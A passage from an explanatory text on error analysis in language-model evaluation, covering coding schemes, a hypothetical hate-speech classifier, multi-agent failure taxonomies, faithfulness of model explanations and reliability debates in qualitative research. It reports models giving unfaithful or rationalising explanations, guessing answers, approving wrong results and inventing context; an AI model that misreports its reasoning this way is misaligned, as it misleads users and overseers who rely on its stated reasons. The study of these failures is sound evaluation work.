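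Four researchers first coded the same 72 answers. After three rounds, they agreed perfectly on relevance and had kappas of 0.63 to 0.76 on the other criteria. A fifth coder then joined, and the five divided another 828 answers among themselves, with a second researcher spot-checking each coder's work. The coders also noted what was wrong with every imperfect answer. These notes, unlike the ratings, helped the team identify patterns such as outdated password advice and a tendency to explain basic terms before answering the question.

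The finished analysis should include a table with the frequency of each category and a measure of coder agreement. Van Miltenburg and colleagues also ask researchers to discuss the errors categorised as "Other" and to publish the codebook and the annotations.

### Visible errors and suspected causes

Anyone can check that a post flagged by classifier A quotes abuse to condemn it, but saying that A flagged the post because it contains a slur is a guess about how A works. A may react to the slur, it may have learned from training posts in which annotators labelled quotations as hateful, or it may ignore the poster's comment when the comment comes last. All three explanations fit the same 30 posts, and each would need a different fix.

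Van Miltenburg and colleagues restrict error analysis to the output text and leave the process that produced it for later investigation. They avoid category names such as "hallucination" and "omission" because these imply something about the process. Sometimes the error comes from the input data rather than the system. If a footballer scored three goals but the match data recorded only one, a program that reports the data perfectly will still write a false summary.

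Even a visible error can fit more than one category. Suppose a basketball summary gives player A two points, when A scored one and player B scored two. An annotator could call this a wrong number or a wrong name, since correcting either would make the sentence true. Analysts can record both, count half an error in each category, or count ambiguous cases separately. They can also set an order of preference in the codebook, such as always choosing "name" over "number", so that annotators at least resolve the case in the same way.

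The distinction between product and process applies to qualitative research in general. In *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation*, Pi, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish grouping what appears in a text from inferring what lies behind it, and warn against mistaking themes for an explanation of a mechanism. Categories have to be coherent and cover the material, but a claim about causes needs evidence that one thing produced the other, which reading alone rarely provides.

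Researchers can get such evidence by changing the input and running the model again. Wu and colleagues built a tool called Errudite for this and tested it on BiDAF, a 2016 question-answering model that selects its answer from a Wikipedia passage. When asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, BiDAF selected John Debney, who had arranged an earlier version, instead of Murray Gold. It appeared to identify the right type of answer, a person, but to select the wrong one because the passage also named someone else. Four of the ten participants in the user study independently suspected this cause of error.

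The tool found 192 errors that fitted the description. The researchers replaced each wrongly chosen name or number with a meaningless symbol and ran BiDAF again:

- In 91 cases, the answer became correct, which is good evidence that the distractor had caused the error.
- In 56 cases, BiDAF gave a different wrong answer, almost always another distractor of the same type.
- In 45 cases, it selected the same stretch of text as before, now with the symbol in it, so something else was probably responsible.

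An analyst who only read the errors could easily have labelled all 192 "distracted" and stopped there. Testing a cause by editing the inputs requires a model that researchers can rerun, and an edit may change more than they intended, a concern several participants raised. For classifier A, the company could replace the slurs in the 30 quoting posts with neutral words. If A still flagged most of them, the slurs could not be the main trigger.

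### What the counts are worth

With a count for each category, the company can estimate how much a repair would improve the score. Suppose its analysts read all 50 of A's false positives and find that 30 quote abuse to condemn it. If A stopped flagging those 30 and nothing else changed, 20 false positives would remain:

F1 = 2 × 150 / (2 × 150 + 20 + 50) = 300 / 370 ≈ 0.81

F1 would rise from 0.75 to 0.81, and precision from 0.75 to 0.88. Catching 30 of the missed hateful posts would raise F1 more, to 0.84, because each one removes a false negative and adds a true positive.

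Both estimates are optimistic, because repairs can cause new errors. Some people quote abuse because they agree with it, and a classifier that has learned to tolerate quotations may let their posts through. If the repair made A miss 18 of its 150 true positives, F1 would return to 0.75. But people who quote abuse to condemn it are often its targets, so the company may want the repair even if the score stays the same.

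The analysts could read every false positive in the test set because there were only 50. In live use there will be too many to read. Suppose moderators have overturned 2,000 of A's flags, and the analysts read a random 40 of them. If 12 of the 40 quote abuse to condemn it, the best estimate is that 30% of all the overturned flags do. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method, runs from roughly 18% to 45%, or from about 360 to about 910 of the overturned flags.

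Rankings of categories are just as uncertain. If another 8 of the 40 posts were friendly insults, a gap of four posts would be too small to show that quotation is the more common problem. Reading 160 posts instead of 40 would roughly halve the width of the interval, but it would not help with disagreements about the categories themselves, since other coders might have put 9 or 16 of the same 40 posts under quotation.

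These calculations also assume a random sample. If the analysts had picked 40 posts that A rated as extremely hateful, the 30% would describe only those posts, however narrow the interval.

### The version taught to software teams

Companies that build products on language models use a faster procedure. In *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, a guide for developers updated in September 2026, Husain and Shankar (2025) call error analysis the most important activity in evaluation. They see its main purpose as helping a team decide which automatic tests to write.

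The unit of analysis is a trace, the full record of one interaction, including intermediate steps such as searches. An expert in the subject reads at least 30 traces and writes free notes on what went wrong. Beginners should usually note only the first failure in each trace, because an early mistake can cause later ones. The expert then groups the notes into a failure taxonomy, a step that qualitative researchers call axial coding, and counts the failures in each category. A language model can help with the grouping.

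After the first 30 traces, an AI agent searches the rest for likely examples of the failures the expert has described, and the expert accepts or rejects its suggestions. The work ends at "theoretical saturation", when further traces stop revealing new failure modes or changing existing ones. Husain and Shankar suggest a working pool of about 100 varied traces.

They prefer a single coder, whom they call a "benevolent dictator". For the hate-speech classifier, this might be the company's most experienced moderator. One coder is cheaper than several and avoids long discussions about definitions, and a team improving its own product may only need a consistent standard. However, nobody can then separate the expert's personal views from the product's faults. A moderator who thinks posts should never repeat a slur would agree with A about all 30 quoting posts and might never create the category.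 The procedure that van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend is slower, but a second independent coder might catch this.

The agent also skews the counts, because it starts from a deliberately varied sample and then looks for failures that the expert has already named, so those categories grow faster than the rest. The final tally is a useful list of problems but a weak estimate of how often each one occurs. skills.sh's *Error Analysis* (2026), a set of instructions for AI coding agents, describes a simpler method in which someone labels each of about 100 representative traces using the finished categories and then calculates failure rates.

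Saturation doesn't guarantee a complete list. A failure that affects 2% of interactions has a 55% chance of being absent from 30 randomly chosen traces, and a 13% chance of being absent from 100. If a failure this rare causes serious harm, the team needs to look for it deliberately.

### A worked example from multi-agent systems

In a multi-agent system, several language model agents divide up a task and send each other messages. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) observed that these systems often do barely better than simpler ones on popular benchmarks, and tried to find out why.

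They built a taxonomy from 150 traces with the help of expert human annotators, who reached a kappa of 0.88 when they applied it independently. It contains 14 failure modes in three categories:

| Category | Examples of failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | Failing to ask for clarification; drifting away from the task; ignoring another agent's input |
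| Checking the result | Stopping too early; approving a wrong result |

The team also developed an LLM judge to apply the taxonomy at a larger scale, and released more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. Developers can learn much more from the 14 failure modes than from a pass rate, because a system whose agents stop too early needs different changes from one whose agents ignore each other.

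Most of these modes, such as repeating a step, are visible in a trace. "Losing the conversation history" is closer to a cause. A reader can see an agent act as if an earlier message did not exist, but would have to check the agent's input to know whether the message was missing or the agent ignored it.

A taxonomy also reflects the systems its builders studied. The agents in Cemri and colleagues' traces shared a workspace and a central coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their information private, as they might when they represent different companies. Its failure modes include one agent confidently reporting that information is missing when it exists, and two parties ending up with inconsistent records. Neither has a counterpart in Cemri and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy, and three of that taxonomy's modes, including lost conversation history,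 do not arise when each agent keeps its own context.

Because failures in these systems can also have several interacting causes, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a taxonomy in which one run can have several labels. Husain and Shankar's rule of noting only the first failure would give a simpler table from the same runs, but would undercount problems that tend to occur late, such as poor checking.

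### Reading the correct outputs too

The communication-failure taxonomy is based only on runs that ended in a wrong answer, and its creators acknowledge that it may miss problems in runs that ended in a correct one. The same limitation affects any analysis based only on errors.

Analysts can't tell from the errors alone whether a feature makes errors more likely. Thirty of A's 50 false positives quote abuse to condemn it. If the test set contains only 40 harmless posts of this kind, A gets 75% of them wrong, and quotation is a serious weakness. If it contains 400, A gets 7.5% of them wrong, not much worse than its 6.25% for harmless posts in general. In that case, these posts make up most of the false positives mainly because they are so common.

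When Wu and colleagues looked at BiDAF's correct answers as well as its errors, they found that possible distractors made almost no difference to its overall accuracy. BiDAF was exactly right on 80% of questions whose answer was a name, date or similar item, and on 79% of those where the passage contained other items of the same type. The 192 "distracted" errors, 5.7% of all its mistakes, had seemed to confirm that similar names led it to wrong answers. Participants who had believed this theory rejected or revised it after making comparisons of this kind. The rewriting experiment still shows that distractors caused many of those 192 mistakes, but BiDAF usually answered correctly when distractors were present.

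*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) makes a similar comparison with Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy. It gives the share of failed and successful runs in which an agent approved a wrong result:

| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Poor checking appeared in nearly all of GPT-OSS-120B's failed runs but also in half of its successful ones, so it is clearly not enough to cause failure on its own. Someone who read only the failed runs would miss this and might conclude that poor checking ruins a run. It may well contribute to failure, since it was more common in failed runs for all three models.

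Correct outputs can also be right for bad reasons. Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, gave language models multiple-choice questions about time series, which are sequences of measurements such as daily temperatures. An LLM judge labelled all the outputs using a taxonomy designed for both right and wrong answers. Among models that worked directly from the raw numbers, 1,147 answers relied on a strategy that did not suit the question. Of these, 88% were wrong, but the other 12%, nearly 140 answers, were right and receive full credit in an accuracy score.

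Guessing accounts for some of this undeserved credit. Random choice would score 40% on one of the two benchmarks and 29% on the other. Some of the models could run code to analyse the data but occasionally answered without doing so. In about half of those cases, the judge concluded that the model had guessed from the question's wording. In another case, a model's code repeatedly failed with syntax errors, so the model assumed that two series were positively correlated in order to choose an option. If that option was correct, someone who read only the wrong answers would not see the guess.

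These labels depend on the judge, whose labels matched the researchers' own 90.3% of the time on 36 examples. The researchers chose this judge from five candidates because it did best on those same examples, so its accuracy on the full set may be somewhat lower. The lucky answers still matter to anyone who plans to use the models, because a bad strategy that works on one question is likely to fail on the next.

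Some of classifier A's 150 true positives may be similar cases. Suppose A flags a hateful post about Muslims because the post mentions Islam. The decision is correct, but A will also flag harmless posts about Ramadan for the same reason. The company's analysts could look for such cases by editing some of the true positives and checking whether A's decisions change.

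## What can a model's explanation tell an evaluator?

Language models can write a reason for each decision, known as a model explanation or rationale. Evaluators can read these for right and wrong decisions alike. Suppose the company tells classifier A to add one sentence of explanation to every decision. The label can be right or wrong and the explanation sound or unsound, which makes four combinations. A flagged all four of these posts as hateful:

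| Combination | Post | Reference label | A's explanation | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, sound explanation | "Immigrants are vermin. Drive them out." | Hateful | Dehumanises immigrants and demands their expulsion | Trust the result for now |
| Right label, unsound explanation | "No Muslim should be allowed to teach." | Hateful | Mentions a religion | Suspect the reasoning and test harmless posts about religion |
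| Wrong label, sound explanation | "Women are too stupid to vote." | Not hateful | Insults women as a group and denies them a right | Question the reference label |
| Wrong label, unsound explanation | "A man called me vermin today because of my headscarf." | Not hateful | Calls Muslims vermin | Record an ordinary error |

An explanation is sound if it describes the post correctly and the description justifies the label under the company's definition of hate speech. F1 depends only on the labels, so the posts about immigrants and Muslim teachers count equally as true positives, and the posts about voting and the headscarf count equally as false positives. If 30 of A's 150 true positives had unsound explanations, F1 would still be 0.75.

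Nearly identical scores can come from reasoning of different quality. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot false definitions of technical terms. GPT-5.2 succeeded 96.1% of the time with its reasoning mode on and 96.2% with it off. Its stated reasoning was almost always correct with the mode on, but some of its right answers came with faulty reasoning when the mode was off. All the models tested would have scored lower if right answers had counted only when the explanation was also correct.

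### Plausibility and faithfulness

A reader can check an explanation against the post, but this does not reveal whether A used the stated reason. NLP researchers therefore distinguish plausibility, whether an explanation convinces a reader, from faithfulness, whether it reflects what produced the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) notes that stated reasoning can be unfaithful by including reasons the model did not use or by leaving out something that affected the answer. A's explanation of the post about immigrants would be unfaithful if A had flagged it only because of the word "vermin" and would also flag a complaint about rats.

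In *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, annotators see the words highlighted as a model's reasons and rate them from 1 to 5 for plausibility and faithfulness. They rate plausibility by considering whether they would have picked similar words, and faithfulness by considering whether the prediction would probably change without those words. Annotators can judge plausibility from their own understanding of the post, but they can only guess at faithfulness unless someone removes the words and runs the model again.

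A convincing explanation is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, because models can justify answers they did not reach. For *HateCOT*, Nghiem and Daumé (2024) built a training set of more than 52,000 examples by giving GPT-3.5 labeled posts and telling it to explain why each label was right. They checked samples of the explanations for coherence and consistency with the label. The explanations could not describe how GPT-3.5 had reached the labels, because it had been given them.

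Asking for an explanation can also change the answers. When Nghiem and Daumé had off-the-shelf Llama models explain before choosing a label, F1 rose on two hate-speech datasets but fell on Latent Hatred, a collection of tweets in which much of the hate is implied. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy in image classification fell from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% when models had to justify their answers in formal logic. An evaluator who reads A's explanations should therefore calculate F1 from the same run, since A might label some posts differently when not asked to explain.

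### Testing whether stated reasons drive the answer

Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they use the model's behaviour to test whether its explanations are faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions about the same kind of explanation.

In one common design, researchers plant a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which a model answers a multiple-choice question, then is given the question again with an added line saying that a Stanford professor favours a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning acknowledges this.

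How often a model's explanation acknowledges a hint varies with the model and the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An evaluator who tested only harmful hints would have concluded that its explanations were almost always candid. In another experiment in the review, reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, but the only hints tested were ones that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user.

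Hint tests have two weaknesses. A model can mention a hint that had no effect on it, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The tests also work only when hints change a model's answers, which happens less often with newer models.

An evaluator can also ask a model what change to the input would reverse its answer, then make that change and run the model again. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the share of edits that reversed the answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The larger models' explanations also overlapped more with the reasons people gave, so plausibility and faithfulness improved together on this test.

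Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, started from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same dataset, such as a patient who differs in one or two features.
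3. A second model predicts the first model's answer to the new case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, and averaged the results over five predicting models. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with gains of 11% to 37%.

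This is the best evidence in favour of models' explanations, but most of the gain does not depend on self-knowledge. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The substitute had no access to the original model's workings, yet its explanations were nearly as useful. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Across the five model families, the gain from the models' own explanations exceeded the gain from substitutes by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, a statistically reliable difference.

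Between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers at risk, it would avoid taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved and killed the men. An analyst who read only the first answer would have coded it as a principle against intervening and found nothing in the text to contradict that reading.

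Gains also differed by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas like this one to 42.8% on diabetes cases. The figures may not apply to classifier A, because hate speech was not among the subjects and the main tests used two-way decisions about short, structured descriptions. An average gain is also weak evidence about any single explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this inconsistency capped the gain for one model, Qwen3-32B, at 77.8%. Its actual gain was 35.6%, so inconsistency accounted for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

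The company could check A's explanations in the same way as suspected causes of error. If A gives a slur as its reason for flagging a post, A should stop flagging the post once someone removes the slur.

### What explanations show when their faithfulness is in doubt

Explanations are also outputs that moderators and users will read. If A removes a post and wrongly tells its writer that she threatened someone, that false accusation is a problem for the company regardless of what produced the decision. Analysts can code explanations as they code error cases, looking for the definitions a model applies and the facts it invents.

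Wang and Song used explanations in this way to study why two of their four models missed more hateful sentences about women than about other groups. They compared each model's explanation for a missed sentence with its explanations for the same sentence about other groups. Hy4 Preview described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but it described the same sentence about trans people as hate speech targeting them as a group.

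This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 sentence templates for which Hy4 Preview missed the version about women, and in 9 of 16 for DeepSeek Flash. In an F1 score, these sentences would count only as false negatives. In the explanations, the models' stated definition of hate speech changes with the group, even though the rest of the sentence stays the same. Wang and Song treat the explanations as criteria the models state, not as causes of their classifications. They identified the contrasts with fixed text patterns instead of reading and coding each explanation, so they may have missed contrasts that were phrased unusually.

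Explanations can also suggest experiments. Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex but not immigration status, to the instructions. DeepSeek Flash then decided that a threat to murder "that woman" did not target her as a member of a protected group, although it classed the same threat as hate speech for all six other groups. Hy4 Preview missed 13 sentences about immigrants that it had caught before, and the reason it gave was that the definition did not mention immigrants. The change in its behaviour is evidence for that reason, because only the definition had changed.

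A tends to flag people who quote abuse to condemn it. The model MiniMax M3.1 Flash made a similar mistake, misclassifying 27 of 173 test sentences that quoted hate speech to challenge it. In its explanations, it identified the quotation but still classified the quoted words as hateful. If A's explanations were similar, teaching it to recognise quotations would probably achieve little, and the company would do better to tell it how to treat them.

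Invented facts are harder to spot because they often sound like helpful background. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 for the context of a tweet that suggested banning Nazis before worrying about the writer's own tweets. GPT-3 replied that the tweet referred to a recent controversy over Twitter's decision to ban certain users. It had only the tweet, so it added the controversy itself. A moderator who believed this might judge the tweet by an event that its writer never had in mind.

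### How explanations change people's judgements

Two studies from 2023 measured how much explanations sway readers. In *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2023) gave ChatGPT 795 tweets from the Latent Hatred dataset, all with the reference label "implicitly hateful". ChatGPT agreed with the label on 636 (80%). Because every tweet had the same label, this figure measures recall, and the study does not show how often ChatGPT would flag harmless tweets.

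Instead of counting the other 159 tweets as errors, Huang and colleagues sent them back to human raters. Three online workers judged each tweet in each of three conditions, and their answers counted as +1 for hateful, −1 for not hateful and 0 for unsure:

| What the workers saw | Mean score |
|---|---|
| The tweet alone | −0.41 |
| The tweet and ChatGPT's explanation | −0.52 |
| The tweet and a human-written explanation from the dataset | +0.29 |

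Workers who saw only the tweet tended to agree with ChatGPT, which suggests that many of the reference labels were debatable. Huang and colleagues considered the human explanations less convincing than ChatGPT's because the average score was closer to zero with the human explanations (0.29) than with ChatGPT's (−0.52). However, compared with the tweet alone, the human explanations moved the average by 0.70 and ChatGPT's by only 0.11. The human explanations were short statements of what a tweet implied, such as "non-white people are enemies". They may have alerted workers to a coded meaning or led them to see one in an innocent tweet, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the scores.

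Another group of workers rated explanations for 100 of the tweets on a seven-point scale. They found ChatGPT's explanations clearer than the human ones (5.39 against 4.68) and about equally informative. But a clear explanation did not mean that ChatGPT would give the same answer again. When asked about the same tweet three times, it answered once that the tweet was hateful, once that it was not and once that this was unclear, with a fluent reason each time.

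Wang and colleagues tested the danger more directly by having GPT-3 explain both why a tweet was hateful and why it was not. They used 100 tweets, ranging from those that all three original annotators had called hateful to those that none had. Of the 2,400 people surveyed, some rated how hateful the tweets were without any explanation, and others did so after reading one or both of GPT-3's explanations. Compared with the ratings made without explanations, the explanations could lead people to misjudge about 20% of the tweets. Showing both explanations side by side reduced the risk.

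Judging by the quality ratings, the danger seems greater for harmless posts. For hateful tweets, people found GPT-3's correct argument much more persuasive than its incorrect one (3.60 against 2.33 out of 5 with the simplest instructions). For harmless tweets, they found the incorrect argument more persuasive (3.37 against 3.03). A moderator who reads a one-sided explanation from classifier A may therefore approve wrongful flags.

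Wang and colleagues call their study a qualitative assessment, but their respondents gave ratings on five-point scales. Huang and colleagues also relied on ratings, except when they inspected the disputed tweets manually and found them debatable or extremely subtle. Neither set of ratings shows which words or claims changed people's minds.

### Explanation quality alongside F1

Three studies from 2026 assess explanations as well as labels. Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, propose an automatic score for explanations of hate-speech decisions. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, built a system that detects and explains hate speech in three languages, and had people assess both parts. De Grazia, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Classification*, compared explanations by a model and by experts for Spanish-language videos, some of them sexist.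 All three studies rely mostly on numbers:

| Study | Scores and ratings | Qualitative part |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and Lee | F1; four automatic sub-scores; yes-or-no judgements by three experts | Case studies of individual posts |
| Liartis and colleagues | F1; five-point ratings; counts of preset fault categories | Optional free-text comments; developers' reading of early outputs |
| De Grazia and colleagues | F1; blinded five-point ratings | Reading of videos that the model misclassified |

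HateXScore averages four sub-scores, each between 0 and 1. They measure whether the explanation states a conclusion, whether it names a protected group, whether the words it quotes affect the decision, and whether these elements are consistent. To test the quoted words, a program masks them and measures how much the model's estimated probability of hate changes. This tests the faithfulness of the choice of words, but not of the argument built on them.

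The explanation scores differed sharply from the F1 scores. On HASOC, one of six datasets, Gemma-2b had the highest F1 of seven models (0.71) but an explanation score of 0.54. GPT-4o had the lowest F1 (0.32) and the highest explanation score (0.83). Part of this difference may come from the scoring rules, which are hard to interpret for posts that a model calls harmless. For these posts, the quotation sub-score is high when masking the quoted words changes little, but the published consistency rule requires it to be low.

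Hu and Lee also examined cases where the model and the reference label disagreed. Three experts sided with the model 74.8% of the time when its explanation scored above 0.5, and 22.7% when it scored lower. The score could therefore help the company decide which reference labels to recheck. One case study is the post "hate white people", which Latent Hatred labels as not hateful. Gemma-9b flagged it and gave a sound explanation, but F1 counts this as an error.

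The 74.8% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts saw the model's explanation before judging the post. The 2023 studies found that explanations can sway such judgements, so some experts may have been persuaded by a good argument for a wrong label. Another case study shows this risk with a post that calls the Klan despicable and uses the phrase "white trash". Its reference label is "not hateful", which a reader could reasonably defend because the post attacks a racist organisation. The model called the post hateful because of the phrase, and its explanation received a perfect score. Anyone rechecking A's disputed labels should judge each post before reading A's explanation.

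Liartis and colleagues recruited 18 people from organisations that work on hate speech, digital rights and online safety. They labelled 1,600 tweets and rated the system's explanations for relevance, completeness and correctness. The system ran on either Claude Sonnet 3.7 or a smaller Llama-based model:

| Language | Claude: F1 | Claude: explanation rating (out of 5) | Llama-based: F1 | Llama-based: explanation rating (out of 5) |
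|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | 4.24 | 0.82 | 3.92 |
| French | 0.93 | 4.45 | 0.81 | 4.40 |
| Greek | 0.83 | 3.35 | 0.84 | 3.19 |

In French, Claude's F1 was 12 points higher than the Llama-based version's, but their explanations received almost the same rating. In Greek, the Llama-based version had a slightly higher F1 and a slightly lower rating. Comparisons between languages are less certain, because the Greek raters may have been stricter. The ratings also partly measure the same thing as F1. Liartis and colleagues point out that explanations for wrongful flags got low marks for content, even when well written, because they defended a wrong decision. Posts that the system failed to flag had no explanation to rate.

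The raters also chose faults from a list, but only for explanations they had marked down. In English and Greek, more than half of the reported faults were irrelevant information. In French, the most common complaint was wordiness. Incorrect details appeared only in Greek and made up less than 2% of the faults there. These percentages describe only the poorly rated explanations, so they do not show how common each fault was overall.

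According to the free-text comments, explanations sometimes exaggerated how toxic a post was, a problem that was not on the list. F1 could not have detected this because it only measures whether posts are flagged correctly. Someone who repeats a mild stereotype and is told that the post is vicious may reject a correct decision to flag it. Liartis and colleagues report this finding in one sentence without saying how many people raised it, so it is worth following up but does not show how common the problem is.

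Reading had also helped earlier, when the developers were refining the system's instructions. They noticed that the system flagged quotations, including news headlines, and told it not to. The error seemed to disappear, though they did not test the change systematically.

De Grazia and colleagues ran the most careful comparison between human and model explanations. Three experts wrote short explanations for 100 videos, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the same videos. Each expert rated pairs of explanations for videos they had not written about, without knowing which was the model's. The ratings covered relevance, informativeness and groundedness (whether the video supports the claims). Only one of the nine comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, with one expert rating the human explanations as more relevant, at 4.66 against 4.37 out of 5.

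De Grazia and colleagues conclude that models can write explanations comparable in quality to those of human annotators. The result is consistent with that conclusion but does not establish it, because each expert rated only about 35 pairs, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. One expert rated the human explanations higher for informativeness (3.94 against 3.40), but the difference fell just short of significance. With nine comparisons, there is also about a one in three chance that at least one would reach significance by luck, if the comparisons were independent.

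The ratings also do not show what the model missed. Its F1 for objectification, which includes portraying women as objects to be conquered, was only 0.25 on videos from TikTok and BitChute and 0.50 on YouTube Shorts. The researchers examined misclassified videos and found that the model detected stereotypes in the speech but missed objectification in the images. In one video, a voice advised men to be cold and calculating while the pictures sexualised women's bodies. An explanation based only on the speech could be accurate and persuasive but still leave out the images.

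## When should analysts agree, and how much does agreement prove?

Anyone who codes classifier A's errors makes dozens of small judgements that another analyst might make differently. Researchers disagree about whether this is a problem.

On the measurement view, a code is a measuring instrument. Suppose the company reports that 60% of A's wrongful flags fall on posts that quote abuse to condemn it, compared with 30% for a rival classifier. Readers can take this gap as a fact about the classifiers only if other trained coders would have sorted the posts in much the same way.

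On the interpretive view, the analyst is the research instrument. A researcher who has spent months with the company's moderators will notice things in an interview that a newcomer would miss, and the newcomer's missing them is not evidence that the researcher is wrong. Requiring agreement may even make the analysis worse by favoring obvious codes, which people agree on most easily. Two coders will probably get a higher kappa for "mentions trust" than for "reads the classifier's confidence as criticism", although the company would learn more from the second.

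### Three kinds of thematic analysis

Braun and Clarke, in *One size fits all?*, blame much of the dispute on the assumption that thematic analysis is one method with one standard of quality. They divide it into three families:

| | Coding reliability | Codebook | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When themes take shape** | Early, often before coding | Mostly early, with later changes in some versions | At the end, from the codes |
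| **Written coding frame** | Yes, fixed | Yes | No |
| **Coders** | Several, working independently | Often a team that divides the data | One is enough |
| **Measured agreement** | Yes | Usually not | No |

Codebook methods are a compromise for applied research, where a team must answer fixed questions by a deadline. Researchers at Britain's National Centre for Social Research developed one of them, framework analysis, in the 1980s for studies of social policy.

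Braun and Clarke consider reliability coefficients meaningless in reflexive analysis, because a coefficient treats the researcher's perspective as a source of error, whereas reflexive researchers use that perspective to produce the findings. They also object to papers that combine reflexive analysis with agreement statistics without noticing the conflict. One of their examples of thin analysis is a study of how mental health patients felt about the routine monitoring of their progress. The study measured inter-rater reliability and reported 18 themes in seven groups, and most of the groups had one-word names such as "distressing" and "disliked". Braun and Clarke think more work could have joined several of these into richer themes.

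The example is consistent with the suspicion that agreement statistics encourage shallow codes, but it cannot show that the statistic caused them. Braun and Clarke note that the study set out to list good and bad aspects of monitoring, and that one of the more structured methods might have suited it better. The same is true of most error analysis on language models. In a conversation quoted in *How to Analyse Interviews* (Crabtree, 2026), they say the best outcome would be for fewer people to use their approach, because many who use it need a different one.

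### What HCI researchers do

McDonald and colleagues examined how often HCI researchers measure agreement. Of 251 qualitative papers from 2016 to 2018 that described their analysis, 32 reported inter-rater reliability. That is 12.7%, or about one in eight, although the summary of the study gives it as about one in nine. At least 107 other papers described reaching agreement in some other way, usually through discussion among the researchers.

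Practice roughly followed Braun and Clarke's distinctions. Ten of the 27 papers that mentioned a codebook reported reliability, compared with 4 of the 65 that named thematic analysis and none of the 13 ethnographic ones. In grounded theory, researchers build a theory through repeated rounds of data collection and coding. Its founders wrote that they had not designed it to make two independent analysts reach the same result, yet 6 of the 44 papers that named it reported reliability.

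McDonald and colleagues offer conditions for deciding:

| Measure agreement when | Do without it when |
|---|---|
| Several coders each take a different part of the data | Codes are a step towards a theory or theme, not the result |
| Coders apply categories fixed in advance | One researcher has unique knowledge of the setting |
| The findings depend on counts or comparisons of counts | Participants interpret their own data |
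| Other researchers are meant to reuse the codebook | Agreement would push out minority perspectives |
| Coders may see what they expect to see | The coding needs almost no interpretation |

They followed these rules in their own review. Two of them had to decide which papers counted as qualitative. Before dividing the papers between them, they both coded the same 70 and got a kappa of 0.85. For simpler questions, such as whether a paper mentioned a particular method, they did not calculate agreement.

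In *Performing Rigor*, McDonald, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, and Seberger (2026) analysed 919 publications that cite it and read some of them closely. They repeatedly found commitments to interpretation alongside expectations of coding, agreement and validation, the mixture that Braun and Clarke criticise. Papers that cite a guide to inter-rater reliability are more likely than most to discuss it, so the finding does not show how common the mixture is in HCI as a whole. McDonald and Seberger want researchers to trace how they reached their understanding, and see less value in "pseudo-quantitative" coding or in positionality statements, short passages in which researchers describe their own backgrounds.

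### Judging a study without a coefficient

If a reviewer cannot ask for a kappa, something else has to separate good interpretive work from bad. Crabtree (2025), in *H is for Human*, proposes five criteria. The paper grew out of a rejection: a journal had turned down a study of how practitioners think about AI risk because it rested on interviews with five people. A reviewer had called many of its points "self-evidently important" but considered them compromised by the small sample. Crabtree would have reviewers ask whether:

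1. the paper explains how the researchers dealt with participants and arrived at the findings;
2. the findings are plain to see in the data presented, a quality Crabtree calls "apodictic";
3. the study introduces or refines a concept that directs attention to something important;
4. the insight could be useful beyond the people studied;
5. the paper makes a case for its relevance to HCI.

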